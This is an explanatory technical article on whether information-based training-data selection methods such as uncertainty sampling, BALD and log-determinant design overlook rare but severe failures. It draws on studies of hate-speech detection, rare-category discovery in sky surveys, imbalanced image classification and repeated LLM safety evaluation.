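# Does choosing training examples for information neglect rare but severe failures?

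## How examples are chosen for information, and what makes a failure rare and severe

Data selection means choosing the examples from which a machine learning model learns. Examples are usually plentiful, but labels, the correct answers that go with them, are scarce. A website can collect a million comments in a day, but somebody has to read a comment before a classifier can learn whether it was a threat. Researchers therefore look for the examples that will teach a model the most per label. The best-known family of methods is active learning, in which researchers train a model repeatedly and use its current state to choose which examples people label next. Statisticians have worked on a closely related problem, optimal experimental design, since the agricultural trials of the early twentieth century.

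Most of these methods rank candidates by some measure of information, such as how uncertain the model's prediction is or how much a new label would change its parameters. The usual measures do not account for the harm a mistake would do. If a comment filter misjudges a borderline joke or lets a death threat through, each counts as one error, and a method that selects for information may choose only jokes to label. Some criteria favour unusual examples, which are a reasonable place to look for rare failures. Whether a method finds or neglects rare, severe failures depends on the exact form of the criterion and on the kind of rarity.

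### The selection loop

*Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) describes the usual arrangement. It starts with a pool of candidate examples to pick from, a seed set of a few examples that already have labels, and a budget, which is the number of labels that somebody will pay for. A model trains on the seed set. A selection criterion, called an acquisition function in the active-learning literature, then gives each candidate in the pool a score. A human annotator labels the candidate with the highest score, the newly labelled example joins the training set, and the model trains again, which changes the scores. The loop runs until the budget runs out.

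In a close variant, the labels already exist but training time is scarce. Kirsch and Gal (2022) call this active sampling in *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information*, and many of the criteria apply with little change.

Methods that choose examples for information are usually compared with random sampling. In one of Settles's examples, a model learning to tell newsgroup posts about baseball from posts about hockey reaches 81% accuracy after 30 labels if the posts with the least certain predictions are labeled, and 73% if random posts are labeled. Yang and Loog (2016), in *A Benchmark and Comparison of Active Learning for Logistic Regression*, ran nine active-learning methods on 44 real data sets and scored each method by the area under its accuracy curve. Accuracy counts every error equally. If the cases where errors are severe make up one in ten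 thousand test examples, a method can get all of them wrong and lose only a hundredth of a percentage point of accuracy.

### Four ways to score an example

Uncertainty sampling picks the examples whose outcome the current model is least sure of. Write $p(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives to label $y$ on input $x$. Least confidence is the predicted chance that the model's top guess is wrong, while entropy takes in the whole distribution:

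$$\text{least confidence} = 1-\max_y p(y\mid x), \qquad H(y\mid x) = -\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log p(y\mid x).$$

Entropy is in nats when computed with natural logarithms. For two labels, entropy and least confidence both peak at a probability of 0.5 and fall to zero at 0 and 1, so they produce the same ranking. Settles points out that least confidence equals the expected 0/1 loss, which is the model's estimate of its chance of mislabelling the input. Counting errors is a kind of harm measure that gives every mistake a weight of 1.

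Expected gradient length measures how far an example would push the model. Training moves the parameters along the gradient of a loss $\ell$, so a long gradient means a large change. Nobody knows the label in advance, so the score is an average over the possible labels, weighted by their predicted probabilities:

$$\text{EGL}(x) = \sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\lVert\nabla \ell(x,y)\rVert .$$

Settles warns that one unusually large feature value can inflate this score without making the example any more instructive.

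Expected information gain goes back to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley. It treats the model's parameters $\theta$ as uncertain and measures how much a label should shrink that uncertainty on average:

$$I(x) = H(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H(\theta\mid x,y)\big] = H(y\mid x) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(y\mid x,\theta)\big].$$

The form on the right, known in machine learning as BALD, is easier to interpret. It is the entropy of the prediction minus the entropy that would remain if we knew the parameters exactly. A coin known to be fair has maximal entropy but no information gain, because tossing it doesn't make anyone better at predicting it. For discrete labels the subtracted term cannot be negative, so a label can never give more information about the parameters than the entropy of the prediction.

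Log-determinant coverage works with an information matrix $\Lambda$, which records how tightly the data pin down the parameters in each direction of feature space. The matrix begins with the prior precision (one over the prior variance), and each labelled example adds a contribution $J(x)$. The gain from an example is

$$\log\det\big(\Lambda + J(x)\big) - \log\det\Lambda .$$

Maximising this determinant is called D-optimal design. *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024) explains that it minimises the volume of the confidence region around the estimated parameters. It also limits the largest prediction error, and *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) relies on this property for preference data. For linear regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the expected information gain is exactly half the log-determinant gain.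 *cvxoptdes* (2026), a paper on experiment-design software, gives the same equivalence when new data extend an existing design.

The four scores are less independent than they look. Kirsch and Gal showed that expected gradient length and several determinant-based methods approximate the same few information quantities. But they did not examine the size of the approximation errors in detail, and two approximations of the same quantity can give a confidently predicted example quite different scores.

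None of the scores distinguishes a severe outcome from a minor one. *Efficient Adaptive Data Acquisition via Pretrained Belief Representations* (2026) notes that information gain treats all outcomes symmetrically, so it cannot target a loss that weights some outcomes more than others. In the more general framework that Huan and colleagues set out, the designer can choose any utility, including information. For example, in *Targeted Active Learning for Bayesian Decision-Making*, Filstroff, Sundin and colleagues (2021) score a label by what it reveals about the best decision.

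### Rare inputs, rare outcomes, severe outcomes

"Rare failure" can mean two different things, and neither of them implies that the failure is severe.

Some failures are rare because the input is rare. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses half of all wheelchair users at night, but such scenes have a low prevalence, meaning they make up a tiny share of the footage. The hard part for a selection method is finding those scenes in the pool, because the problem is obvious once an annotator has labelled a handful of them.

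A rare outcome can also occur on an ordinary input. Language models usually sample their answers at random, so one prompt can get a thousand harmless replies and then a dangerous one. If a prompt fails with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of seeing no failure in $N$ independent attempts is $(1-p)^N$. At $p = 0.01$, five attempts miss the failure 95% of the time, and 150 attempts still miss it 22% of the time.

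Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, measured this effect. They ran Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight language model, on 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench, five times per prompt and then, in a separate run, 150 times. The share of unsafe responses was nearly the same in both runs (7.50% and 7.54%), but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response roughly doubled, from 771 to 1,554. Of the 4,923 prompts that produced no unsafe responses in the first run, 790 produced at least one in the longer run.

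Some of those 790 are probably labelling errors. In a check of 200 responses, a human rater disagreed with about one in five of the failures that the automated judge had flagged, and one false alarm in 150 attempts is enough to count a prompt as failing. Still, the general pattern follows from the arithmetic. Five attempts per prompt can give an accurate average over responses but miss half of the prompts that can fail.

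Broadwater and Broadwater record each response as a failure or not, so a mildly inappropriate reply counts as much as a recipe for a weapon. Severity, the harm done if a given failure happens, has to be measured separately. In robotics, the measure can come from physics, since a collision at high speed is worse than a bump. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) uses speed, obstacle distance and sensing quality to weight missed failures by their consequences. At the classifier's natural operating point, this weighting cut the weighted total of missed events from 313 to 82. The classifier flagged possible failures more readily but did not become fundamentally better at recognising them. The added protection came mainly in states that looked harmless by distance and sensing quality but preceded severe events.

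Some harms are hard to put on a scale. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) uses "catastrophe" only for errors that nobody can repair, such as a deadly crash that a self-driving car cannot make up for by driving well afterwards. In Plaut's model, losses have no upper limit, and a learner that always begins by trying something, whatever the input, can have infinite expected regret in the worst case. A severity of 10,000 is therefore a convenience for harms that people are willing to trade off against many smaller ones, and it works badly for irreparable harms.

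### The model's probability and the true frequency

Uncertainty, expected gradient length and information gain all use $p(y\mid x)$, the model's predicted probability. The harm depends on $p^{*}(x)$, how often the failure really occurs. Early in active learning, when the model has trained on a few dozen labels, these probabilities can differ greatly. If the model gives a failure probability of 0.001 to an input that actually fails one time in twenty, its entropy there is 0.0079 nats. The entropy would be the same if the prediction were correct.

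A confident error can then go uncorrected, because a confident prediction gets a low score and the example is never labelled. Yang and Loog show this on an artificial data set with two large clusters in the middle and smaller ones towards the edges. Each run began with two labelled points, one per class. When both lay in the middle clusters, the first decision boundary was badly wrong, and most of the methods kept selecting points near it and never reached the small clusters. Over 1,000 repetitions, random sampling did far better than eight of the nine active-learning methods, including uncertainty sampling and a form of expected gradient length. The ninth, which also favours points far from those already labelled, did better than random sampling.

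That data set was designed to make uncertainty sampling fail, so it shows that the method can fail this way but gives little evidence of how often it does. On the 44 real data sets, uncertainty sampling had the best average rank of all the methods by accuracy, the usual measure.

Determinant methods have a similar weakness. Outside linear models, the information in an example depends on the unknown parameters, so the designer has to evaluate the information matrix at a best guess of their values. Huan and colleagues call this approach relatively crude and caution that the resulting design may depend sharply on the guess.

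### Expected harm and the tail

Expected harm is the probability of a failure times its severity. For a single input that is $p^{*}(x)\,s(x)$. For a deployed system it is a sum over everything that comes in:

$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_x \pi(x)\,p^{*}(x)\,s(x),$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the share of deployment inputs of kind $x$. Rare inputs have a small $\pi$, rare outcomes a small $p^{*}$, and severe outcomes a large $s$. A failure can be rare in either sense and still dominate the sum.

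An average can hide how the harm is distributed. One common way to look at the tail, the worst small fraction of outcomes, is conditional value at risk, or CVaR: the average loss within the worst fraction $\alpha$. Curi, Jegelka and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning*, use the formula

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(L) = \min_{\ell}\ \Big\{\ell + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,L-\ell)\big]\Big\}.$$

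If the loss varies continuously, the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the mean of all losses above the $1-\alpha$ quantile. A system that does 10,000 units of harm once in a thousand runs and none otherwise has an average harm of 10. Its CVaR is 1,000 at the 1% level, because failures make up a tenth of the worst 1% of runs, and 10,000 at the 0.1% level. A system that does 1 unit of harm in half its runs and none otherwise has an average harm of 0.5 and a CVaR of 1 at both levels.

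Curi and colleagues also describe CVaR as the highest average loss obtainable by reweighting the examples, with no example's weight growing by a factor of more than $1/\alpha$. They use this reweighting to train models on hard examples more often. However, their $L$ is the training loss, which does not measure harm. Under the usual logarithmic loss, a failure to which the model gave a probability of 0.001 has a loss of 6.9, and one to which it gave 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, whether the failure is a typo or a death. CVaR therefore accounts for severity only if $L$ already does.

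Estimating any of these quantities by plain sampling goes badly when failures are rare. With a failure rate of 0.001, a thousand random runs turn up no failure at all 37% of the time. Importance sampling gets round this by drawing rare events more often than they occur and reweighting them to keep the averages correct. If the real distribution is $P$ and the sampler draws from $Q$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[f(X)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{Q}\!\left[f(X)\,\frac{P(X)}{Q(X)}\right],$$

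as long as $Q$ gives some probability to every event that contributes to the average. Suppose that $Q$ produces failures half the time. Each failure then gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, and after a thousand draws the standard error of the estimated failure rate is about 3% of the true value. Plain sampling would leave it at about 100%. The catch is that building such a $Q$ takes a fair idea of where the failures are.

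Curi and colleagues oversample without the correcting weights because they want a model that does well in the tail and don't need an unbiased average.

### Two cases with opposite rankings

In a small example that combines the scores with harm, a logistic model predicts whether a system will fail on a given input, and every feature vector has length 1. Case A has a predicted failure probability of 0.5, and a failure causes 1 unit of harm. Case B has a predicted failure probability of 0.001, and a failure causes 10,000 units. We first assume that both probabilities are correct.

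If the predicted failure probability is $p$, the logistic loss has a gradient of length $(1-p)\lVert x\rVert$ when the label is "failure" and $p\lVert x\rVert$ when it is "no failure". Weighting each length by the probability of its label and adding the two gives $2p(1-p)\lVert x\rVert$, the formula in Yang and Loog's paper.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted failure probability | 0.5 | 0.001 |
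| Severity | 1 | 10,000 |
| Least confidence | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.693 | 0.0079 |
| Expected gradient length | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| Expected harm | 0.5 | 10 |

A's entropy is 88 times B's and its expected gradient length is 250 times B's, but B's expected harm is 20 times A's. Raising the severity of B to a billion would not change the entropy or the expected gradient length.

If case B were labelled and turned out to be a failure, it would be very instructive, since the gradient would have a length of 0.999, about twice what either label would produce on case A. But the predicted chance of that failure is only one in a thousand, and the gradient score weights each outcome by its predicted chance, so case B still scores low. Its information gain is also low, because the BALD formula limits information gain to the entropy, which is 0.0079 nats for case B.

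Expected harm measures what is at stake, but B is worth examining further only if the 0.001 might be wrong. If that estimate is already known to be accurate, one more label on B will almost certainly be "no failure" and change nothing. But if the true rate were 0.05, the expected harm would be 500, while the entropy, which is calculated from the estimate, would still be 0.0079.

### When the log-determinant rewards the unfamiliar

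Log-determinant coverage should do better, and in a linear model it does, because it gives higher scores to examples in directions of feature space that the data have not covered. Suppose the prior precision is 1 in every direction and the noise variance is 1, so that each example with a unit feature vector adds 1 to the precision along its own direction. If 1,000 labelled examples all lie along one direction, that direction has a precision of 1,001, and one more example there adds $\log(1002/1001)$, or about 0.001, to the log-determinant. An example in an unseen orthogonal direction adds $\log 2$, or 0.693, and neither gain depends on the predicted outcome.

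The logistic model behaves differently, because each example's contribution to the information matrix carries a factor of $p(1-p)$. In a familiar direction where the model predicts 0.5, each example adds 0.25 to the precision. A thousand of them raise it from 1 to 251, and the gain from the next one is about 0.001. In an unseen direction where the model predicts a failure probability of 0.001, the first example adds 0.000999 to a precision of 1. That gain is also about 0.001, so the first example in the unseen direction is about as informative as the 1,001st in the familiar one.

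This requires a model that is confident without data. With a prior centred on zero, the prediction in an unseen direction would be 0.5, and the first example would gain $\log 1.25$, or 0.223, more than 200 times the gain in the familiar direction. The problem arises when the confidence comes from elsewhere, such as earlier training on other data in which almost everything was harmless. *Gone Fishing* (2021) describes the same dependence on confidence in BADGE, a method that uses examples' gradients to build batches. A large determinant requires gradients that are long as well as varied, and a confident prediction makes them short.

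Practical methods do not always keep the probability factor. *FisherSFT* (Deb, Thekumparampil and colleagues, 2025) chooses sentences for fine-tuning language models by log-determinant gain, starting from the identity matrix, which amounts to a prior precision of 1. The full information matrix for such a model has $dL$ rows and columns, where $d$ is the number of features (about 1,000) and $L$ is the vocabulary size (more than 100,000 tokens). To avoid working with a matrix that large, *FisherSFT* replaces the probability factor with a constant lower bound. Because the constant is the same for every sentence, it does not affect the ranking, and the method reduces to the linear version. An unseen direction therefore adds 0.693 however confident the model is.

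This version of the score is wrong as a measure of information, because a label with a predicted probability of 0.001 can carry at most 0.0079 nats on average. The error may still help find neglected failures, but only those whose inputs look unusual in the model's features. A dangerous request that lies along the same feature direction as a thousand innocent ones has an information gain of 0.001 under either version.

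### Neglect compared with what

Suppose a pool holds 100,000 candidates, of which 100 resemble case B and the rest resemble case A, and the budget is 1,000 labels. The first ranking by entropy selects only A-type examples. Random sampling selects one B-type example on average, and none in 37% of draws. Ranking by expected harm selects all 100 B-type examples.

So entropy neglects the B-type cases. On average, it labels one fewer of them than random sampling would, and a hundred fewer than the harm-weighted ideal. A criterion can beat random sampling on rare cases in an experiment and still fall far short of that ideal. If it only matches random sampling, neither may have found anything. Even labelling all 100 B-type inputs, as the ideal does, would turn up no failure about nine times in ten, because each input fails only once in a thousand times.

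A method can also miss a failure because the failure was never in the pool. If those 100 candidates had not been collected, all three methods would have found none of them, and the fault would lie with whoever assembled the pool. For rare outcomes, the input must be in the pool and the failure must also show up in the sample. The 790 prompts that failed only in Broadwater and Broadwater's longer run had been in the pool from the start, each with five clean answers.

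## Rare hate speech: uncertainty sampling and the cases a model is sure about

Hate speech against religious groups makes up a small part of most comment collections, often 1% or less. Labelling comments at random finds it slowly, since at a prevalence of 1% a thousand labels yield about ten examples. Active learning might speed this up, but it needs a seed set that already contains some hateful comments, which somebody has to find by other means. Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, tested what happens when the seed set covers only one part of the target class. On hate speech, uncertainty sampling left the classifier worse than random sampling did at recognising the parts that the seed set missed.

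### Where the seed set comes from

People usually find their first examples with a keyword search, which favours the part of the class that uses those words. Silcock and Löwe give the example of news coverage of contraception. "The pill" is too ambiguous to search for. "Birth control" looks precise, but articles that use it lean heavily towards Catholic perspectives, so someone who starts with that search has a biased seed set and probably doesn't know it.

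*A Comparison of Approaches for Imbalanced Classification Problems* (Wankmüller, 2022) reviews evidence that people are bad at writing keyword lists. Each person tends to list only a small part of the possible terms, and different people's lists tend to overlap little. In Wankmüller's own tests, active learning with 1,000 labels beat keyword lists on three retrieval tasks, one of which was finding posts offensive to disabled people. Its F1 score, which combines the share of relevant documents a classifier finds with the share of its finds that are relevant, was 0.194 to 0.476 higher. F1 covers each class as a whole, so it doesn't show whether active learning found new kinds of offensive post or more of the kinds it started with.

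### A seed set with one religion in it

Silcock and Löwe designed their experiment to separate those two possibilities. They used the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which has 39,565 social media comments, each rated by several annotators. A comment belonged to the target class if its average hate score exceeded 1 and every annotator agreed that it targeted a religion. The training pool of 31,587 comments contained 424 target comments, or 1.34%. The hate score is continuous and could have served as a rough measure of severity, but the experiment used only whether it exceeded 1.

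Each run started from a seed set of 100 comments, half of them hateful. In the biased condition, all 50 hateful comments were about Muslims, the largest subgroup. The pool also held 240 hateful comments about Jews, Christians, Hindus and other groups. In each of the ten rounds that followed, the researchers added 100 labelled comments and retrained DistilRoBERTa, a small pretrained language model, on everything labelled so far. They ran each method 25 times.

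A second task used AG News, a collection of news articles. World and Sports articles together formed the rare class, which made up 1% of the pool. The seed set contained World articles but no Sports articles.

Silcock and Löwe compared random sampling with eight selection criteria. Least confidence and BALD look for documents near the model's decision boundary, and BADGE looks for documents with long, varied gradients. Contrastive active learning picks documents whose predictions differ from those of their nearest labelled neighbours. Core-Set repeatedly takes the document farthest from anything already labelled or selected. Discriminative active learning trains a second classifier to tell labelled documents from unlabelled ones, then selects the documents that this classifier most confidently identifies as unlabelled. They also tried two class-balanced versions of discriminative active learning,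 which even out the numbers of candidates that the model predicts to be inside and outside the target class.

The table shows average test results after the last round. Recall is the share of a group's target documents that the final classifier catches.

| Selection criterion | Hate speech: recall on omitted groups | Hate speech: recall on Muslims | Hate speech: F1 | AG News: recall on Sports | AG News: F1 |
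|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Least confidence | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| BALD | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Core-Set | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| BADGE | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Contrastive | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Discriminative | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Discriminative, balanced v1 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
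| Discriminative, balanced v2 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

On AG News, the biased seed set hardly mattered. All eight criteria recovered 86 to 91% of the Sports articles, far more than random sampling did, and least confidence had the best F1. On hate speech, least confidence caught only 2% of the omitted groups, compared with 17% for random sampling and 55% for discriminative active learning.

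### How a confident mistake stays unlabelled

Silcock and Löwe attribute the failure to the classifier's misplaced confidence, which also kept most methods from sampling the small clusters in Yang and Loog's artificial data. After the first round, the classifier has been trained on 50 hateful comments, all about Muslims. If it then gives an antisemitic comment a 2% probability of belonging to the target class, that comment's least-confidence score is 0.02, while the comments at the top of the ranking score close to 0.5. With more than 31,000 candidates and 100 labels per round, the annotator never reaches a comment that scores 0.02. The labels go to comments that resemble the seed examples, so the classifier gets better at recognizing anti-Muslim hate speech but gets no evidence that would change the 2% estimate.

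Using a pretrained language model did not break this loop on this corpus. It could have done so if the model's representations had separated the missing groups from harmless comments, even with no labelled examples of those groups.

The comments that least-confidence sampling selected for labelling partly fit the account. Over the ten rounds it found 69 target comments, 39% of them about the omitted groups, which made up 64% of the target comments in the pool. It labelled roughly 42 of the 134 remaining target comments about Muslims and 27 of the 240 about the omitted groups.

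But a thousand random draws from this pool would contain, on average, about eight comments from the omitted groups. Least confidence labelled 27, more than three times as many, yet its classifier recognised such comments far less often. Misplaced confidence explains why the search favoured the known group, but not why the classifier did so badly with the examples it had.

Results from unbiased seed sets also suggest that seed bias was not the only problem. When Silcock and Löwe drew the 50 hateful comments from the whole target class, least confidence still caught only 5% of the class, against 35% for random sampling. One plausible reason is that most of the labels went to harmless comments near the decision boundary, as 931 of the thousand did in the biased runs. Such comments look something like religious hate speech, and a classifier trained largely on them may rarely flag anything. Silcock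 and Löwe do not test this explanation.

So the 2% probably reflects both a search that favoured the group in the seed set and a classifier that learned little about hate speech of any kind.

### Why F1 hides the missing groups

F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flagged documents that belong to the target class. F1 weights each subgroup by its size. For example, a target class might contain 100 comments, 90 about one group and 10 about another. A classifier that catches 81 of the 90 and none of the 10, with a precision of 0.9, has an F1 of 0.85. If it also caught nine of the 10 at the same precision, its F1 would be 0.90. Missing the smaller group entirely therefore lowers F1 by about five points, and a slightly different training run could change it by as much.

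In the hate-speech experiment, the balanced v1 method had the highest F1, at 0.18, but discriminative active learning, balanced v2, random sampling and BADGE were not significantly worse. Among these five methods, recall on the omitted groups ranged from 10% for BADGE to 55% for discriminative active learning. Someone choosing by F1 would have had little reason to prefer either. Outside an experiment, nobody has the subgroup labels needed to check this recall, because a team that knew which groups were missing could search for them.

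Even the best result here is modest. Precision stayed below 0.2 for every method, so more than four in five flagged comments were false alarms. Discriminative active learning caught an average of 17% of the comments in the subgroup where it did worst, but that figure is crude because one subgroup has only one comment in the test set.

### An unexplained difference between two methods

Discriminative active learning may have succeeded because it ignores the classifier's predicted probabilities. It selects documents unlike those already labelled, so it can pick a document even when the classifier is confidently wrong about it. Of the 101 target comments it selected, 94 came from the omitted groups.

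Core-Set's results are hard to reconcile with this explanation. It also selects documents far from the labelled set and ignores the predicted probabilities, but on hate speech it picked few target comments and recovered 16% of the omitted groups, about the same as random sampling. Silcock and Löwe say their experiments do not explain the difference.

Looking for unfamiliar documents also has a drawback, because most unfamiliar documents in a pool that is 99% background are background. On AG News, discriminative active learning found 83 target articles, compared with 219 for least confidence, and its F1 was 0.10 lower.

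Silcock and Löwe used only two datasets, one classifier and one labelling budget, and the seed sets were more extreme than a keyword search would usually produce. The ranking of the methods could easily change in other settings, and it did change on images.

### An X, a circle and a sky survey

Researchers noticed this kind of neglect long before pretrained language models. *DEUCE* (2025), a paper on active learning without a seed set, traces the term "missed cluster effect" to work on text classification by Schütze and colleagues in 2006. Pelleg and Moore had already described the problem for an astronomer going through sky-survey images in *Active Learning for Anomaly and Rare-Category Detection* (2004).

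In their example, current theory explains 99.9% of the objects in the survey. Almost all the rest are boring anomalies, such as satellite trails and optical artefacts, and only 1% of the anomalies (0.001% of all objects) are worth telescope time. Ranking objects by strangeness would mostly turn up the boring ones. The astronomer judges whether an anomaly matters after seeing it, much as an annotator would have to judge severity.

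Pelleg and Moore illustrate the search problem with 2,100 points in a plane, of which 2,000 form a large X and 100 form a small circle. The model is a mixture of two Gaussians, one for each class, and it starts with no labels. Because the X is so much bigger, the model fits one Gaussian to each arm of the X and absorbs the circle into one of them. In each round, a selection method then has to choose 35 points for an expert to label.

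One option is to show the expert the points to which the model assigns the lowest likelihood. These lie at the tips of the X, farther from the centre of their Gaussian than the circle is. Labelling them changes the model a little, and the next round picks more points at the extremes. The expert would have to label all the outliers before reaching the circle, which could take hundreds of labels in a noisy data set.

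Uncertainty sampling misses the circle for a different reason. It picks points that are about equally likely to belong to two Gaussians, but the model assigns the circle to a single arm with high probability. A point is ambiguous only if it could plausibly belong to several known categories, which is rarely true of points from an undiscovered category. Merging the two lists doesn't help in this example, because the circle isn't near the top of either.

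Pelleg and Moore's solution, interleaving, uses the fact that the circle looks ordinary compared with the whole data set but odd compared with the arm that absorbed it. For each Gaussian, they rank only the points that belong to it by how poorly it fits them, so the sizes of the categories don't affect the ranking. The expert then sees the top candidates from each list alternately. In the example, most of the candidates still lie along the arms, but two are inside the circle, and labels for those two are enough for the model to classify everything correctly in the next round.

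On real data, Pelleg and Moore counted how many labels the expert needed to give before seeing at least one member of every category. In a sky survey of 1.4 million objects, the smallest category had 24 members, and the expert saw one of them after 250 labels. Random sampling would take more than 50,000 on average. On a space shuttle data set, interleaving found all seven categories in five rounds, while the low-likelihood method took eleven.

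The results varied by data set. On a noisy abalone data set, random sampling was the best method in the long run. On network-intrusion logs, the low-likelihood method did poorly by itself, but alternating it with uncertainty sampling worked as well as interleaving. Uncertainty sampling alone performed badly in the synthetic experiment and on the abalone data.

### A decision boundary in the wrong place

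The model had not learned the circle category at all. Uncertainty sampling can also fail when the model has learned the rare class but puts its boundary in the wrong place. *GALAXY* (Zhang, Katz-Samuels and Nowak, 2022) studied this problem in image classifiers under extreme class imbalance.

Uncertainty sampling can miss a rare class even when the model perfectly ranks the images in the pool by their score for that class, with all the rare images at one end. Because the model has trained mostly on common images, its score of 0.5 may fall well inside the common part of the ranking. Uncertainty sampling selects a batch of images with scores nearest 0.5, so all of them can be common. Zhang and colleagues prove that in the worst case the expected number of rare images in the batch is zero.

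GALAXY searches for the true boundary between rare and common images instead of using 0.5. It starts with a labelled rare image and a labelled common one, and selects the image halfway between them in the ranking for labelling. If that image is common, the boundary must lie on the rare side of it, so the method discards the other half and repeats. Once it has found the boundary, it selects equal numbers of images from each side for labelling.

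Halving gets to the rare end quickly. Suppose the first $z$ labels are all common and $n'$ candidates then remain, with every possible number of rare images among them equally likely, from one up to all but one. Zhang and colleagues show that the expected numbers of rare and common labels satisfy

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[m_{\text{rare}}]}{\mathbb{E}[m_{\text{common}}]} \;\ge\; \frac{\tfrac12\log_2 n'}{z+\tfrac12\log_2 n'} .$$

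Ten common labels in a row cut a stretch of about a million images to around 1,024, so rare images made up at most about one in a thousand of the original. The bound is then 5/15, or at least one rare label for every three common ones.

In eight image-classification settings built from standard benchmarks, GALAXY needed the fewest labels to reach a given balanced accuracy. This measure averages the accuracy on each class, so small classes count as much as large ones. On one set of house-number photographs, GALAXY reached 92% with 1,700 labels, while the next best method needed 2,500.

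The proof depends on the ranking. It allows for a few randomly flipped labels, but not for a whole cluster of rare images that the model confidently places at the common end. Bisection would discard that cluster along with everything else on that side. In the hate-speech experiment, the model may well have confidently placed comments about the omitted groups at the common end too.

A follow-up paper, *Improved Algorithm for Deep Active Learning under Imbalance via Optimal Separation* (2023), describes a related weakness. A network that is still in training cannot perfectly separate the classes, so there is no single clean boundary for GALAXY to find. Another group, Zhang, Li and colleagues, later tested GALAXY on ten imbalanced text and image tasks without label noise in *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors* (2026). With a fifth of the pool labelled, plain confidence sampling, a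 form of uncertainty sampling, had a higher balanced accuracy on the pool than GALAXY in eight of the ten tasks, and it beat random sampling in all ten.

### Rare classes that uncertainty sampling finds

Several other experiments favour uncertainty sampling on classes far rarer than 1%. Mussmann, Jia and Liang (2020), in *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks*, trained models to spot duplicate questions on the website Quora. Only about one in 190,000 of all possible pairs in their test set was a duplicate. Average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall, was 2.4% for models trained on the original data set, for which people had picked similar-looking pairs in advance. It rose to 32.5% with uncertainty sampling that started from a seed set picked in a similar way. When the task was matching questions to sentences that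 answer them, it rose from 2.4% to 20.1%.

Much of the gain came from better negative examples. The original data contained few unrelated pairs, so the models matched unrelated questions with high confidence. The gain is measured against a fixed data set, because random sampling would have needed some 300,000 labels to find one duplicate. Average precision, like F1, does not show which kinds of duplicate a model misses.

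In *Positive-First Most Ambiguous*, Zaher, Buisson and Joly (2026) measured how much of a rare class each method reached in an image retrieval task. A user starts with one picture of something and five pictures of other things, and wants to find all the other pictures of that thing in a large collection. In each of 25 rounds, the user labels ten images, and a simple linear classifier retrains on features extracted from them by DINOv2, a pretrained vision model. The researchers divided each class into 32 clusters of similar images and defined coverage as the share of those clusters from which the user had seen at least one image.

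They compared four methods on a version of the CIFAR-100 image collection in which the average class makes up 1% of the images.

| Selection criterion | Coverage of the class | Share of the class found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling | 0.899 | 0.610 | 0.857 |
| Random sampling | 0.111 | 0.036 | 0.381 |
| Discriminative | 0.096 | 0.032 | 0.321 |
| Core-Set | 0.087 | 0.035 | 0.164 |

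This is nearly the opposite of the hate-speech result. Uncertainty sampling reached 90% of the clusters, and discriminative active learning did slightly worse than random sampling. Zaher and colleagues argue that methods built to represent the whole pool use their labels on the majority, which here means images the user doesn't want.

They also improved on uncertainty sampling. Most images near the boundary are negatives, so their method first takes images the classifier scores at 0.5 or above, starting with those closest to 0.5, and goes below 0.5 only if the batch isn't full. This raised coverage on the same images from 0.899 to 0.954. On a plant collection whose median class makes up 0.01% of the images, the two methods were almost level, at 0.684 and 0.678, and both missed about a third of the clusters.

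Rostami and Goodwin (2026), in *FunnelAL*, later repeated the comparison, starting from one positive and one negative image. Their own method selects likely positives at first and mixes in uncertain images later. On three benchmarks, it found positives faster than uncertainty sampling, which was slowed by exploring uncertain cases from the first rounds. On the largest collection, 2.15 million wildlife and plant photographs, uncertainty sampling and Zaher and colleagues' method ended with better classifiers than Rostami and Goodwin's method did.

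### What decides between the two results

Rarity doesn't distinguish the successes from the failures, and it doesn't determine how hard a class is to learn. The duplicate questions were thousands of times rarer than the hateful comments, and AG News had nearly the same prevalence as the hate-speech corpus.

The difference depends on how the current model scores the rare cases that nobody has labelled yet. In the image study, a pretrained vision model had probably already grouped similar pictures together, so one positive example was enough to give the rest of the class scores near the boundary. Labelling uncertain images then led from one cluster to the next. Uncertainty sampling helps when unlabelled rare cases score near the boundary and a few labels are enough to teach the model what they have in common. It does not select them if the model is confident that they are harmless.

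A labelled example from every subgroup is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Least confidence recovered 90% of the Sports articles starting from a seed set that contained none. Some of them must have scored high enough to be shown to an annotator, and Sports articles seem to have been easy to recognise after that. On hate speech, the method still did poorly with a seed set drawn from the whole target class.

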